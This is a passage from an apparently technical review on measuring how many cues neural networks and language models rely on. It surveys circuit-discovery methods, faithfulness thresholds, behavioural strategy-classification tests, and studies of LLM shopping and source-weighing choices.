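where *hᵢ*(*x*) is the output of part *i* on the clean prompt, *hᵢ*(*x̃*) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and *gⱼ* is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to part *j*, averaged over several points between the two prompts. An edge scores highly if the sending part behaves differently on the two prompts and the receiving part influences the answer.

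The experimenter then keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, ignoring signs, and gives all the others their corrupted values. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measures the result by

*F*(*k*) = [ *Y*(circuit with *k* edges) − *Y*(corrupted) ] / [ *Y*(clean) − *Y*(corrupted) ],

where *Y* is the logit difference. *F* is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the fully corrupted one. Plotted against *k*, it is an insertion curve for edges, and the size of the circuit is the smallest *k* at which the curve reaches a chosen threshold.

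The same percentage can mean different things in different papers. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names. If this swap exactly reverses the logit difference, a circuit with no preference between the names has an *F* of 0.5. A circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference, like the one with 26 heads, would have an *F* of about 0.94.

Some researchers choose the size in advance. Kisako and colleagues compare circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.85. Fixed percentages are convenient for checking whether two tasks use the same edges, but only the faithfulness threshold gives a size that depends on the behaviour.

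### One task in two versions of one model

Elimadi asked whether a model whose internal features look simpler also has smaller circuits. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, while the other had adversarial training, in which half of the training signal came from text whose internal word representations an attack had shifted to cause errors. Afterwards the two models picked the right name in 99.6% and 99.4% of sentences, so ability was unlikely to explain any difference in their circuits.

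Elimadi used a *sparse autoencoder* to count internal features. This second network learns to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries, or *features*, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The dictionary had 12,288 features for one layer, with about 32 active per token.

On the name task, 1,612 features were active at the relevant words in the ordinary model and 1,196 in the adversarially trained one, 26% fewer. Reaching 90% of the total attribution took 343 features in the ordinary model and 276 in the adversarially trained one. Those are 21% and 23% of the active features, so the attribution was spread over fewer features but was not more concentrated among them.

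The number of edges needed for the same task was:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A circuit size means little without the faithfulness threshold used to measure it. The ordinary model's circuit is 3% of the graph at 85% faithfulness and half of the graph at 95%. Depending on the threshold, adversarial training appears to double the circuit's size, leave it unchanged or make it eight times smaller.

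The curves behind these numbers show why the threshold matters so much:

| Edges kept | *F*, ordinary training | *F*, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The ordinary model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so raising the threshold from 0.87 to 0.91 multiplies the circuit's size by eight. The adversarially trained model's curve falls from 0.97 to 0.92 when 2,000 more edges are added. If a circuit had to stay above 0.95 as edges were added, this model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and the eightfold gap between the models would shrink to twofold. Elimadi also tested only certain sizes, so a circuit reported as needing 1,000 edges might need as few as 513.

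The advantage at high faithfulness is well supported within this setting. It appeared in all four adversarially trained versions that passed Elimadi's checks, and in another pair of models trained on different text. The result at 70% faithfulness is weaker, because the order reversed in the pair trained on different text, with 512 edges after adversarial training and 1,000 after ordinary training. Elimadi also considers any fragment below 85% too unfaithful to call a circuit.

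A different ranking of the edges might also give smaller circuits. With only the 32 top-scoring edges, the ordinary model had an *F* of −1.08, far worse than with every edge corrupted. Elimadi suggests this is because ranking by size alone includes edges that favour the wrong name. The counts are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit, just as a poor ranking of pixels or words gives an upper limit on the number of cues.

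The size of the circuit needed also depends on the task. On prompts that need an end year later than a given start year, 128 edges were enough for a faithfulness of 0.88 in both models. The adversarially trained model was worse at this task, so Elimadi does not use the task to compare the two models.

### Parts that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, rather than the model failing as they had expected, because other heads began copying the name. They called the eight most influential of these heads *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while others did something else, such as attending to both names equally. A possible cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks that have substitutes.

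Backup parts make a circuit resemble "any yes". If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either can produce the answer, then one copy is a perfectly faithful circuit, but removing it from the full model doesn't change the answer. A search for the smallest faithful circuit therefore finds only one copy, and removing one part at a time may miss both.

Wang and colleagues therefore also require *completeness*. For every set *K* of parts in the circuit *C*, removing *K* should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model *M*:

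| *P*(*C* without *K*) − *P*(*M* without *K*) | should be small,

where *P* is the average logit difference. When they chose *K* at random or removed whole groups of similar heads, the gap was small. When they searched for the worst case, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 26 heads reproduce the behaviour well but don't account for everything the model can fall back on.

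Other behaviours have no small set of important heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn made-up labels from a prompt. The prompt might pair complaints with "bar" and compliments with "foo", then ask for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 heads, about ninety *reader* heads compare the new sentence with the earlier ones and copy the labels of those that match. About two dozen others, the *brakes*, suppress the label that came last.

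Gao and Gao measure the model's preference by its *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. No head directly contributed more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao conclude that searching for one responsible head would be futile, and they report groups of heads that share a function instead of a minimal set.

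The final circuit has 189 heads. Keeping these and replacing all the others at the position where the model answers more than doubled the margin, from 0.55 to 1.44 with symbols as labels and from 1.14 to 2.40 with rare words. On balance, the omitted heads had been lowering the margin. An earlier set of 79 heads fell short of the full model's margin by 0.28 with symbols and 0.47 with rare words. A set between these sizes might match the full margin exactly, but only because it omitted some heads that raise the margin and others that lower it, and their effects cancelled out. So a faithfulness of 1 doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains every part that matters.

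The test also left every position before the answer untouched, so the 189 heads are enough to read the examples but not necessarily to process them. The result also depended on what replaced the other heads' outputs. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text instead of over similar prompts, an early 67-head version of the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

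"Majority" has 462 minimal sufficient subsets when every cue is yes, and networks can have many sufficient circuits for the same reason. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was yes. Many of its circuits gave the right answer on every input. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations, which assigned different logical operations to its units.

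Makou and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of open language models. They gave the model five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it had to copy the target as the next word. They varied only how common the words were. Their search deleted each edge whose removal changed the model's output by less than a threshold, and it produced 75 circuits.

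In the largest model, two circuits found from separate samples of equally common words shared only about 39% of their combined edges. Circuits for words of different frequency shared 37%. Most of this variation came from the search, which selects among interchangeable edges, rather than from different mechanisms for rare and common words. Edges found for only one frequency improved copying at the other frequencies almost as much as at their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

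The apparent size of a circuit also depends on how strictly one tests it. Makou and colleagues distinguish a strict test, which keeps only the selected edges, from a looser one, which keeps every outgoing edge of any part with at least one selected edge. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes only the looser test needs more edges than its reported size indicates.

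Adding edges doesn't always help, as the dip in the adversarially trained model's curve shows. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* that parts of a network can interfere with each other, so a working circuit may fail when parts are added. In their circuit experiments, they check that removing any single part makes the circuit fail. As with masked pixels, this check can miss a much smaller working circuit that can be found only by removing several parts at once.

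A circuit can also be large because it combines several mechanisms. Edge scores are usually averages over hundreds of prompts, and those prompts may call for different computations. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box, and kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found from sums alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and one found from boxes alone had 0.12 on sums. The mixed circuit contained two mechanisms, but this could not be seen from its high faithfulness.

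Circuits can also differ between variants of one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each task, for example with active and passive sentences, and found a circuit for each variant. Each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. A circuit for a whole dataset may therefore be much larger than the circuit behind any one decision. Averaging attribution scores over inputs inflates the number of cues in the same way.

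### Comparing models of different sizes

Makou and colleagues found circuits in models that span a twentyfold range of sizes. The last column of the table is the average share of edges kept times the size of the graph.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Average share kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 |
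| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 |

Depending on how common the words were, the share ranged from 29% to 32% in the smallest model and from 2.5% to 3.2% in the largest. The largest model's circuit still has more than five times as many edges as the smallest's, so its smaller share doesn't mean that it copies words with a simpler circuit. The two models also don't perform the task equally well, since the smallest copies the right word in only 30% to 67% of cases.

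Pythia-1.4b has a smaller circuit than Pythia-410m, but the choice of search threshold could explain the difference. Comparing these two models seems fairer because their graphs are the same size and both copy well. However, the search used a looser threshold for Pythia-1.4b, and its circuit reproduced the model's output less closely. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit sizes by a factor of two to three, more than the difference between the two models.

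The search method can matter even more. When Makou and colleagues used edge attribution patching to select circuits of the same size, the circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the models larger than Pythia-160m. Circuits found by removing edges one by one had recovered 79% to 99%.

### Circuits made small by training

Another way to get a small circuit is to train a model to have one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed the parts that a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits show how a network can perform a task with few connections, but an ordinary network may spread the same task over many more.

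*Circuit condensation* starts from an existing model instead. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Remove the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model, using only the remaining edges, reproduces the original model's outputs.
4. Keep the change if accuracy on the task and predictions on other text stay within 5% of their original levels. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

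Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one that edge attribution patching found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without step 3, the same cycle gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, condensation left 24 heads, compared with 61 in a circuit of similar accuracy from the unchanged model.

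Senthil Kumar tried every subset of edges in 19 condensed circuits of at most 13 edges each. Eleven of them contained no smaller circuit that worked. In the worst case, 3 of a circuit's 12 edges were enough. Exact results like these are rare in work on language models because there are usually far too many subsets to test.

These answers apply to the retrained model, however. Condensed models gave the same answer as the originals in a median of 96.5% of test cases, and nearly all their edges had also ranked highly in the original. This is good evidence that condensation keeps part of the original mechanism, but two models can give the same answers while using different numbers of parts. On the name task, condensation kept all three name movers but dropped three of the original's eight backups. So 24 heads could be enough after retraining, while the original's circuit may be as large as the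 search without retraining suggests. The edge counts also leave out the computation inside each part and in the added weights.

### Heads, neurons and learned features

Circuit sizes for the name task include 26 heads, 1,000 edges and 1,612 features, all for versions of GPT-2 Small. None of these figures can be converted into the others, and even "edge" has more than one meaning. Elimadi's graph of the model has 32,491 edges, while Senthil Kumar's has 2,041, because Senthil Kumar counts a single connection from an earlier part into all the attention heads of a layer where Elimadi counts 36, three for each of the twelve heads.

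Attention heads and MLPs are coarse units for measuring circuit size. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 neurons, so a circuit with one MLP may use a few neurons or thousands. Counting neurons would distinguish these cases, but researchers have long suspected that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. This is a main reason they use sparse autoencoders, whose features are meant to separate the concepts.

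A count of features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. The experimenter chooses how many features the autoencoder has in its dictionary and how many may be active at once. Elimadi cites work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn substantially different features. Elimadi's own counts for the ordinary model were fairly stable across three autoencoders, ranging from 1,556 to 1,634 active features, but all three had the same dictionary size and limit on active features.

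Counting neurons may still be workable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis* that circuits made of individual neurons contain only a small share of the model's neurons.

If this holds across models and behaviours, neurons would be a better unit for comparing circuits, because they are part of the network and can be defined without a second network. But even a neuron with one clear function may depend on many cues. For example, a neuron that signals a favourable review could add up evidence from fifty words.

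### From the circuit back to the cues

The four rules over eleven cues show that circuit size is a poor measure of the number of cues. A single neuron can compute any of these rules by adding up the weighted cues and comparing the total with a threshold. Each circuit therefore has one neuron, but the smallest sufficient subsets on the all-yes input have one, eleven, six and one cues. Attention heads can combine cues in the same way. One of the readers in Qwen3-4B divided its attention among up to nine examples with matching labels.

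A decision that depends on a single cue can still use a large circuit. In the sentence about Mary and John, the third name determines which of the two the model should choose, so changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" reverses the answer. GPT-2 Small uses dozens of heads to act on that one word. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads record whether an example sentence was, say, a complaint or a compliment. They all write this along a single direction in the model's internal state, so together they pass on effectively one number.

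The circuit may not reveal which cue the model used. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared prompts in which a pronoun gives someone's gender, such as "She identifies as", with prompts that only suggest it through a stereotype, such as "The nurse identifies as". In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found from the stereotype prompts had a faithfulness of 1.0 on the pronoun prompts, so the same edges served both kinds of cue.

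Tracing the circuit back to the words of the prompt would connect the two counts. This requires a graph that includes the input words and has a separate edge for each position. Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so their circuits can't show which words the model used. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit back to particular words and found that the heads that steer attention away from "John" rely mainly on where that name first appeared. Altering this position signal in the earlier heads had at least 88% of the effect of altering the steering heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions the same had less than 8% of that effect.

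They then tested the traced cue by changing the input. If the model relies on a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John in the same place, the share was only 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause.

Gao and Gao used a similar control to test what the model uses from each example sentence. Replacing one sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08. The cue each sentence provides is therefore its class, although the model may need several words to determine it.

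One could turn such a trace into a count by starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean words one at a time, letting each affect the output only through the circuit. The number of words needed to reach the threshold is the size of a sufficient subset of cues.

This count would cover only the words that differ between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names, for instance, "gave" and "to" stay the same and would not be counted, even though the model needs them to predict that a recipient comes next. The count also needs to be checked on the full network by changing the other words while holding the traced ones fixed. If the decision changes, at least one of the changed words affects the output through a route that the circuit left out.

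## Behavioural tests that set cues against each other

Psychologists study people's decisions by varying the cues, recording the choices and looking for a rule that predicts them. Unlike circuit tracing, this method doesn't require access to a network's internal parts, so it works on any network whose inputs an experimenter can write, including commercial language models. It can also set weaker cues against a stronger one, which masking cannot.

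### Items on which the rules disagree

Suppose a network chooses between options A and B using eleven cues. The best cue favours A and the other ten favour B. Take-the-best picks A because it stops searching at the best cue, which discriminates between the options. Tallying picks B by ten cues to one. A weighted sum picks A only if the best cue's weight exceeds the other ten weights combined.

Most items are less informative, because the rules often agree. If each of the eleven cues independently favours A or B with equal probability, the best cue and the majority agree on 62% of items. They agree more often when the cues are accurate. If each cue independently points to the better option 90% of the time, any single cue agrees with the majority on 90% of items, so a one-cue rule would predict 90% of the choices of a network that counts all eleven.

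One conflict item isn't enough either. A network that picks A may be following the best cue, or it may always pick the first option. A network that picks B may be tallying, or it may be following any one of the other ten cues. A better test sets each cue in turn against the other ten, in both directions, for a total of 22 items. The four rules respond as follows:

| Rule | Yes outputs when one cue is yes and ten are no | Yes outputs when one cue is no and ten are yes |
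|---|---|---|
| Any yes | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All yes | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Majority | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Best cue first | 1 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

"Any yes" and "all yes" each give a single answer across all 22 items, so the test also needs the all-yes and all-no inputs to distinguish them from a network that never changes its answer. For "best cue first", the two exceptional items show which cue decides. The "majority" pattern shows that no single cue can outweigh the rest, but it doesn't show how many cues take part, because a vote among three of the eleven cues would give the same pattern.

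### Strategy classification

*Strategy classification* compares several candidate rules on items where they disagree. Real choices contain errors, so each rule needs an error rate. Peltola and colleagues let every choice depart from take-the-best with a probability ε below one half. If the rule predicts *C* choices correctly and *W* wrongly, and has to guess on *U* items because no cue discriminates, the probability of the data is

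*L* = (1 − ε)^*C* × ε^*W* × (1/2)^*U*.

Suppose a network follows the best cue on 80 of 100 items where that cue opposes the other ten. These choices are over 200 million times as probable under take-the-best with an error rate of 0.2 as under tallying, which can predict them no better than random guessing. If the two rules agreed on all 100 items, the choices would be equally probable under both.

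The comparison is harder if the experimenter doesn't know how the network ranks the cues. Peltola and colleagues point out that *M* cues have *M*! possible orders and 2^*M* sets of directions. For eleven cues, that makes about 82 billion versions of take-the-best, and some might fit a small sample by chance. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the order on some items and test it on others.

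The result also depends on which rules are on the list. Jagadish and colleagues built an automated system that adds rules to the list. It designs items on which its two current rules disagree, collects choices and rewrites the rule that did worse. In tests on simulated choices from take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum, the system started with the two rules that had not generated the choices and usually came close to the right one within five rounds. It still did so when coin flips replaced half of the choices. For a rule that always follows one particular cue, the system needed up to 20 rounds to match the choices. Jagadish and colleagues attribute such delays to a bias towards rules that are already common in the literature.

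*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) applied the system to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. The system started with take-the-best and tallying and discarded both. In one of its two final theories, Centaur checks cues in order of validity and may stop at one that differs enough between the options, but uses a weighted sum if no cue stops the search. Under that theory, Centaur decides on one cue for some items and on several for others. Centaur was trained to imitate people, so this is weak evidence about other networks.

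### Regression on choices

Judgment researchers also use *policy capturing*, which *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes as estimating cue weights from repeated judgments of objects whose cues vary. For choices between A and B, the usual model is a logistic regression,

ln[ P(A) / P(B) ] = β₀ + Σ β*ᵢdᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is how much better A is than B on cue *i*, and β*ᵢ* is the weight of that cue. The constant β₀ captures a general preference for whichever option carries the label A.

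The method is weak when cues are correlated. Suppose cues 1 and 2 always agree. The network's choices can then be used to estimate only the sum of the two weights, so a network that uses both cues equally looks the same as one that ignores cue 2. Many variable-selection programs would keep one cue and drop the other, which makes a network that uses both appear to depend on fewer cues than it does.

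Strong but imperfect correlation has the same effect, but milder. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two cues makes the standard error of each weight 3.2 times as large as it would be if the cues were uncorrelated. A weight that would have been four standard errors from zero is then only 1.25 away, so a count of statistically significant cues would probably omit it. If the experimenter doesn't record cue 2, the regression adds 95% of cue 2's weight to cue 1's, even if the network ignores cue 1.

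Correlating each cue with the choices separately can also overcount the cues, because a policy that uses only one cue will seem to use every cue correlated with it.

Designed items avoid these problems. Market researchers use *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between invented products. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that nearly uncorrelated attributes let researchers estimate each attribute's effect separately. This is easier with networks than with people, because a network can answer all 2,048 combinations of eleven yes/no cues, which would tire a person. But some combinations, such as a luxury car at the price of a bicycle, may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's policy on those may differ from its policy on ordinary inputs. Masked images have the same problem.

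Even with independent cues, a random sample of inputs may not reveal some rules. With the cues and output coded as 1 or −1, a linear regression on all 2,048 inputs gives the first cue a weight of 1 under "best cue first" and each cue a weight of 0.246 under "majority". Under "any yes" and "all yes", each weight is only 0.001, because all but one input produce the same output. A random sample of 300 inputs would usually leave out that one input.

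A regression also assumes that the effects of the cues add up. *ConjointNet* (2025) notes that researchers must specify non-compensatory rules in advance to model them properly. A good fit by a weighted sum therefore does not rule out that a one-reason rule would fit equally well.

### Language models that weigh several attributes

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used such a regression on four families of language models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. Freedman and Toni varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, then fitted the weights on 400 problems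 and tested them on 100 others.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. Equal weights predicted 69.2%, and a rule that chose the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. The models therefore gave some attributes more weight than others. But they did not use every attribute listed. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the regression identified that attribute as the main reason for a choice in less than 2% of cases.

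They report the attributes' shares of the total weight for two of the models:

| Model and task | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, policies | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Ministral-3-14B, software | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both policies look compensatory. In each, the second and third attributes together outweigh the first when all three differ by one level, and the effective number of cues, calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares, is about 3.5 out of 4.

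Random errors in a take-the-best policy are unlikely to explain such even weights. If a network followed take-the-best exactly on pairs like these, with all three levels equally common, a linear regression on which option is better on each attribute would give the top attribute about 74% of the total weight. Random errors would shrink all the weights by the same factor, so that share would not change. It is far from 40%, although the comparison is rough because Freedman and Toni used logistic regression and the size of the differences.

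A different one-reason policy could produce the same weights by picking one attribute at random for each decision, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.16, and following it. Its average choices would match those of an additive model, although each decision would depend on a single attribute. Repeating an item on which the most heavily weighted attribute favours A and the other three favour B could distinguish the two. The random policy would pick A in about 40% of repetitions, while a consistent weighted sum would pick B nearly every time. Freedman and Toni tested neither this policy nor take-the-best.

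The weights were tested by changing the attributes. Setting the top attribute to "medium" for both options changed 46% of Qwen3-14B's policy choices and 38% of Ministral's software choices. Changing less important attributes generally had smaller effects. This confirms that the top attribute matters, but take-the-best would also change many of its choices when the options tied on its first cue.

Asking the model which attribute decided its choice is simpler but unreliable. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni examined 314 mismatches in three settings. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of them, and removing the named one changed it in 36%. Some of the mismatches occurred because the leading attribute was only slightly ahead, since disagreement fell to 11% in the quarter of cases where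 it was furthest ahead.

### Shopping agents that follow the rating

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found what looks like the opposite. They had 17 language models shop on a simulated website. In each trial, a model saw two similar products and put one in the cart. The products differed in customer rating and price, and in some trials one of them carried a *nudge*, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how much the probability of choosing a product changes, in percentage points, when it has the stated advantage. In the last column, both products have the same rating.

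| Agent | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Seen first | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 13.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 | 1.3 |
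| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | not tested |

Llama 4 Maverick mostly chose the higher-rated product, and when the ratings were equal it almost always chose the cheaper one. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents use hierarchical rules. Take-the-best similarly moves to its second cue when the options tie on the first. In another experiment, they varied the size of the differences between options and found that larger differences did not strongly increase the effect, a response they describe as nearly binary. Take-the-best also considers only which option is better on a cue, regardless of how much better it is.

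The jump in the price effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because price would also decide under a weighted sum once the ratings are equal. The shopping experiment also used different product pairs for the equal-rating trials. With only two cues, it cannot show whether several weak cues together can outweigh a strong one. The same limit applies to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), whose running example is a choice between a standard and a fancy jar of jam that differ in price and quality. Such a choice can show how much quality a model will give up for a lower price.

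Comparing all four effects from the original trials gives a better test. If the effects are additive, one cue can outweigh the other three combined in 11 of the 17 agents. That cue is the rating in nine agents and the order in which the agent saw the products in the other two. For o3, the rating effect is 77.6 points and the other three total 36.3. In the remaining six agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the three weaker effects together exceed the strongest. Some margins are small, and the calculation ignores everything else on the product page, as well as any interactions between the cues. Still, it suggests that the same task produces nearly one-cue policies in some language models and compensatory ones in others.

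GPT-4.1 Nano's policy uses only one cue, the fewest in the table, and that cue is irrelevant to product quality. Showing that a network uses few cues therefore doesn't show that it uses the important ones.

The small effects for people don't show that each person weighed many cues. Cherep and colleagues pooled the choices of 30 participants. If half always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the average price effect would be zero, even though each person used only price. Pooling a single agent's choices across different kinds of product could hide its priorities in the same way.

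*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a larger choice set, fitting a regression to the choices Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made among eight products. All three models' choices depended on price, rating and the number of reviews. Position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.1% of the time when it was in the last position and about seven times as often when it was in the first.

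### Cues that a model recognises but does not use

A network may ignore a cue because it can't extract the cue from the input, or because it extracts the cue but doesn't use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated these possibilities in 13 language models. In each scenario, two sources make conflicting reports. One source has been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate request, which report to believe. They then swap the two records and leave everything else unchanged.

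They also varied when the reported events happened, the order of the reports in the text, and whether reports rested on independent evidence. The table shows how far each change moved the models' choices, in percentage points:

| Model | Names the better source | Swapping the records | Independent evidence | Time of the event | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
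| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always named the better source, but swapping the records never changed its choices overall. Testing whether the model could report this cue, or whether its internal state contained it, would therefore have counted a cue that had no effect on the decision.

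GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record when the other cues were held constant, and almost always followed the time of the event in the trials that varied it. So it uses at least two cues, although one may be enough for each decision. These figures don't show which cue it would follow if a reliable source gave an outdated report, or whether several weaker cues could together reverse its choice. Independent evidence had an effect of only 0.7 points when the sources' records and the quality of the evidence also varied, but 42.3 points in a simpler comparison between two speakers who shared one piece of evidence and two who had separate evidence. Stronger cues may have decided the answers in the first test regardless of independence.

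The wording of the prompt can change the policy. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the records originally moved choices by 1.0 point. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts next to the question, the effect rose to 25.6 points. Organising the facts into a structured record and adding a principle for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points. The model's weights stayed the same, so a count of the cues a language model uses applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model.

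Swapping labels gives a similar measure for language models that grade text. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were reversed. The labels had an effect, but most choices would have been the same either way.

### Why training can favour one cue

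The strongest evidence that networks can ignore nearly all available cues comes from datasets built to test this. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each input had one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, any one of which was enough to predict the class. A feature is simple if a single straight boundary separates the classes, and complex if several are needed.

After training, the experimenters randomised one group of features at a time, which broke that group's connection with the class. Performance stayed perfect when they randomised all 249 complex features, but fell to chance when they randomised the one simple feature. The networks relied on the simple feature even though they had enough capacity to use all of them.

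The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Networks trained on these images used only the digit, even though a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. If each half of the image counts as one cue, the networks depended on one cue. But recognising the digit may take dozens of pixels, so the result doesn't show that they depended on only a few pixels.

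These experiments also favour frugality because the simple feature already predicted the label perfectly, so using the others could not have reduced errors. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic data, where features are easier to define. In ordinary data, each cue is usually imperfect, so a second one can help.

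Hermann and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network's choice of features depends jointly on how well a feature predicts the class and how easily the network can extract it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a similar trade-off in terms of data compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule and again for every example the rule fails to predict well:

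total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × average cost per example.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits to encode each example, while a more complex rule takes 1,100 bits and then 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description below 2,500 examples, and the complex rule gives the shorter one above that. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly synthetic data switched features in the order this theory predicts. More data can therefore move a network away from a shortcut. This does not necessarily increase the number of cues the network depends on, because the complex rule may also use a single cue that is harder to extract.

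Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, showed how a limit on the network itself can produce the classic heuristics. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one example to the next, on thousands of small choice problems. In each problem it compared pairs of options with four numerical features and learned from ten rounds of feedback. The network's output was a set of weights for the features, so Binz and colleagues could read its policy directly. Training minimised

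prediction error + β × description length,

where the description length is the number of bits needed to store the network's learning procedure, and β sets the price of each bit.

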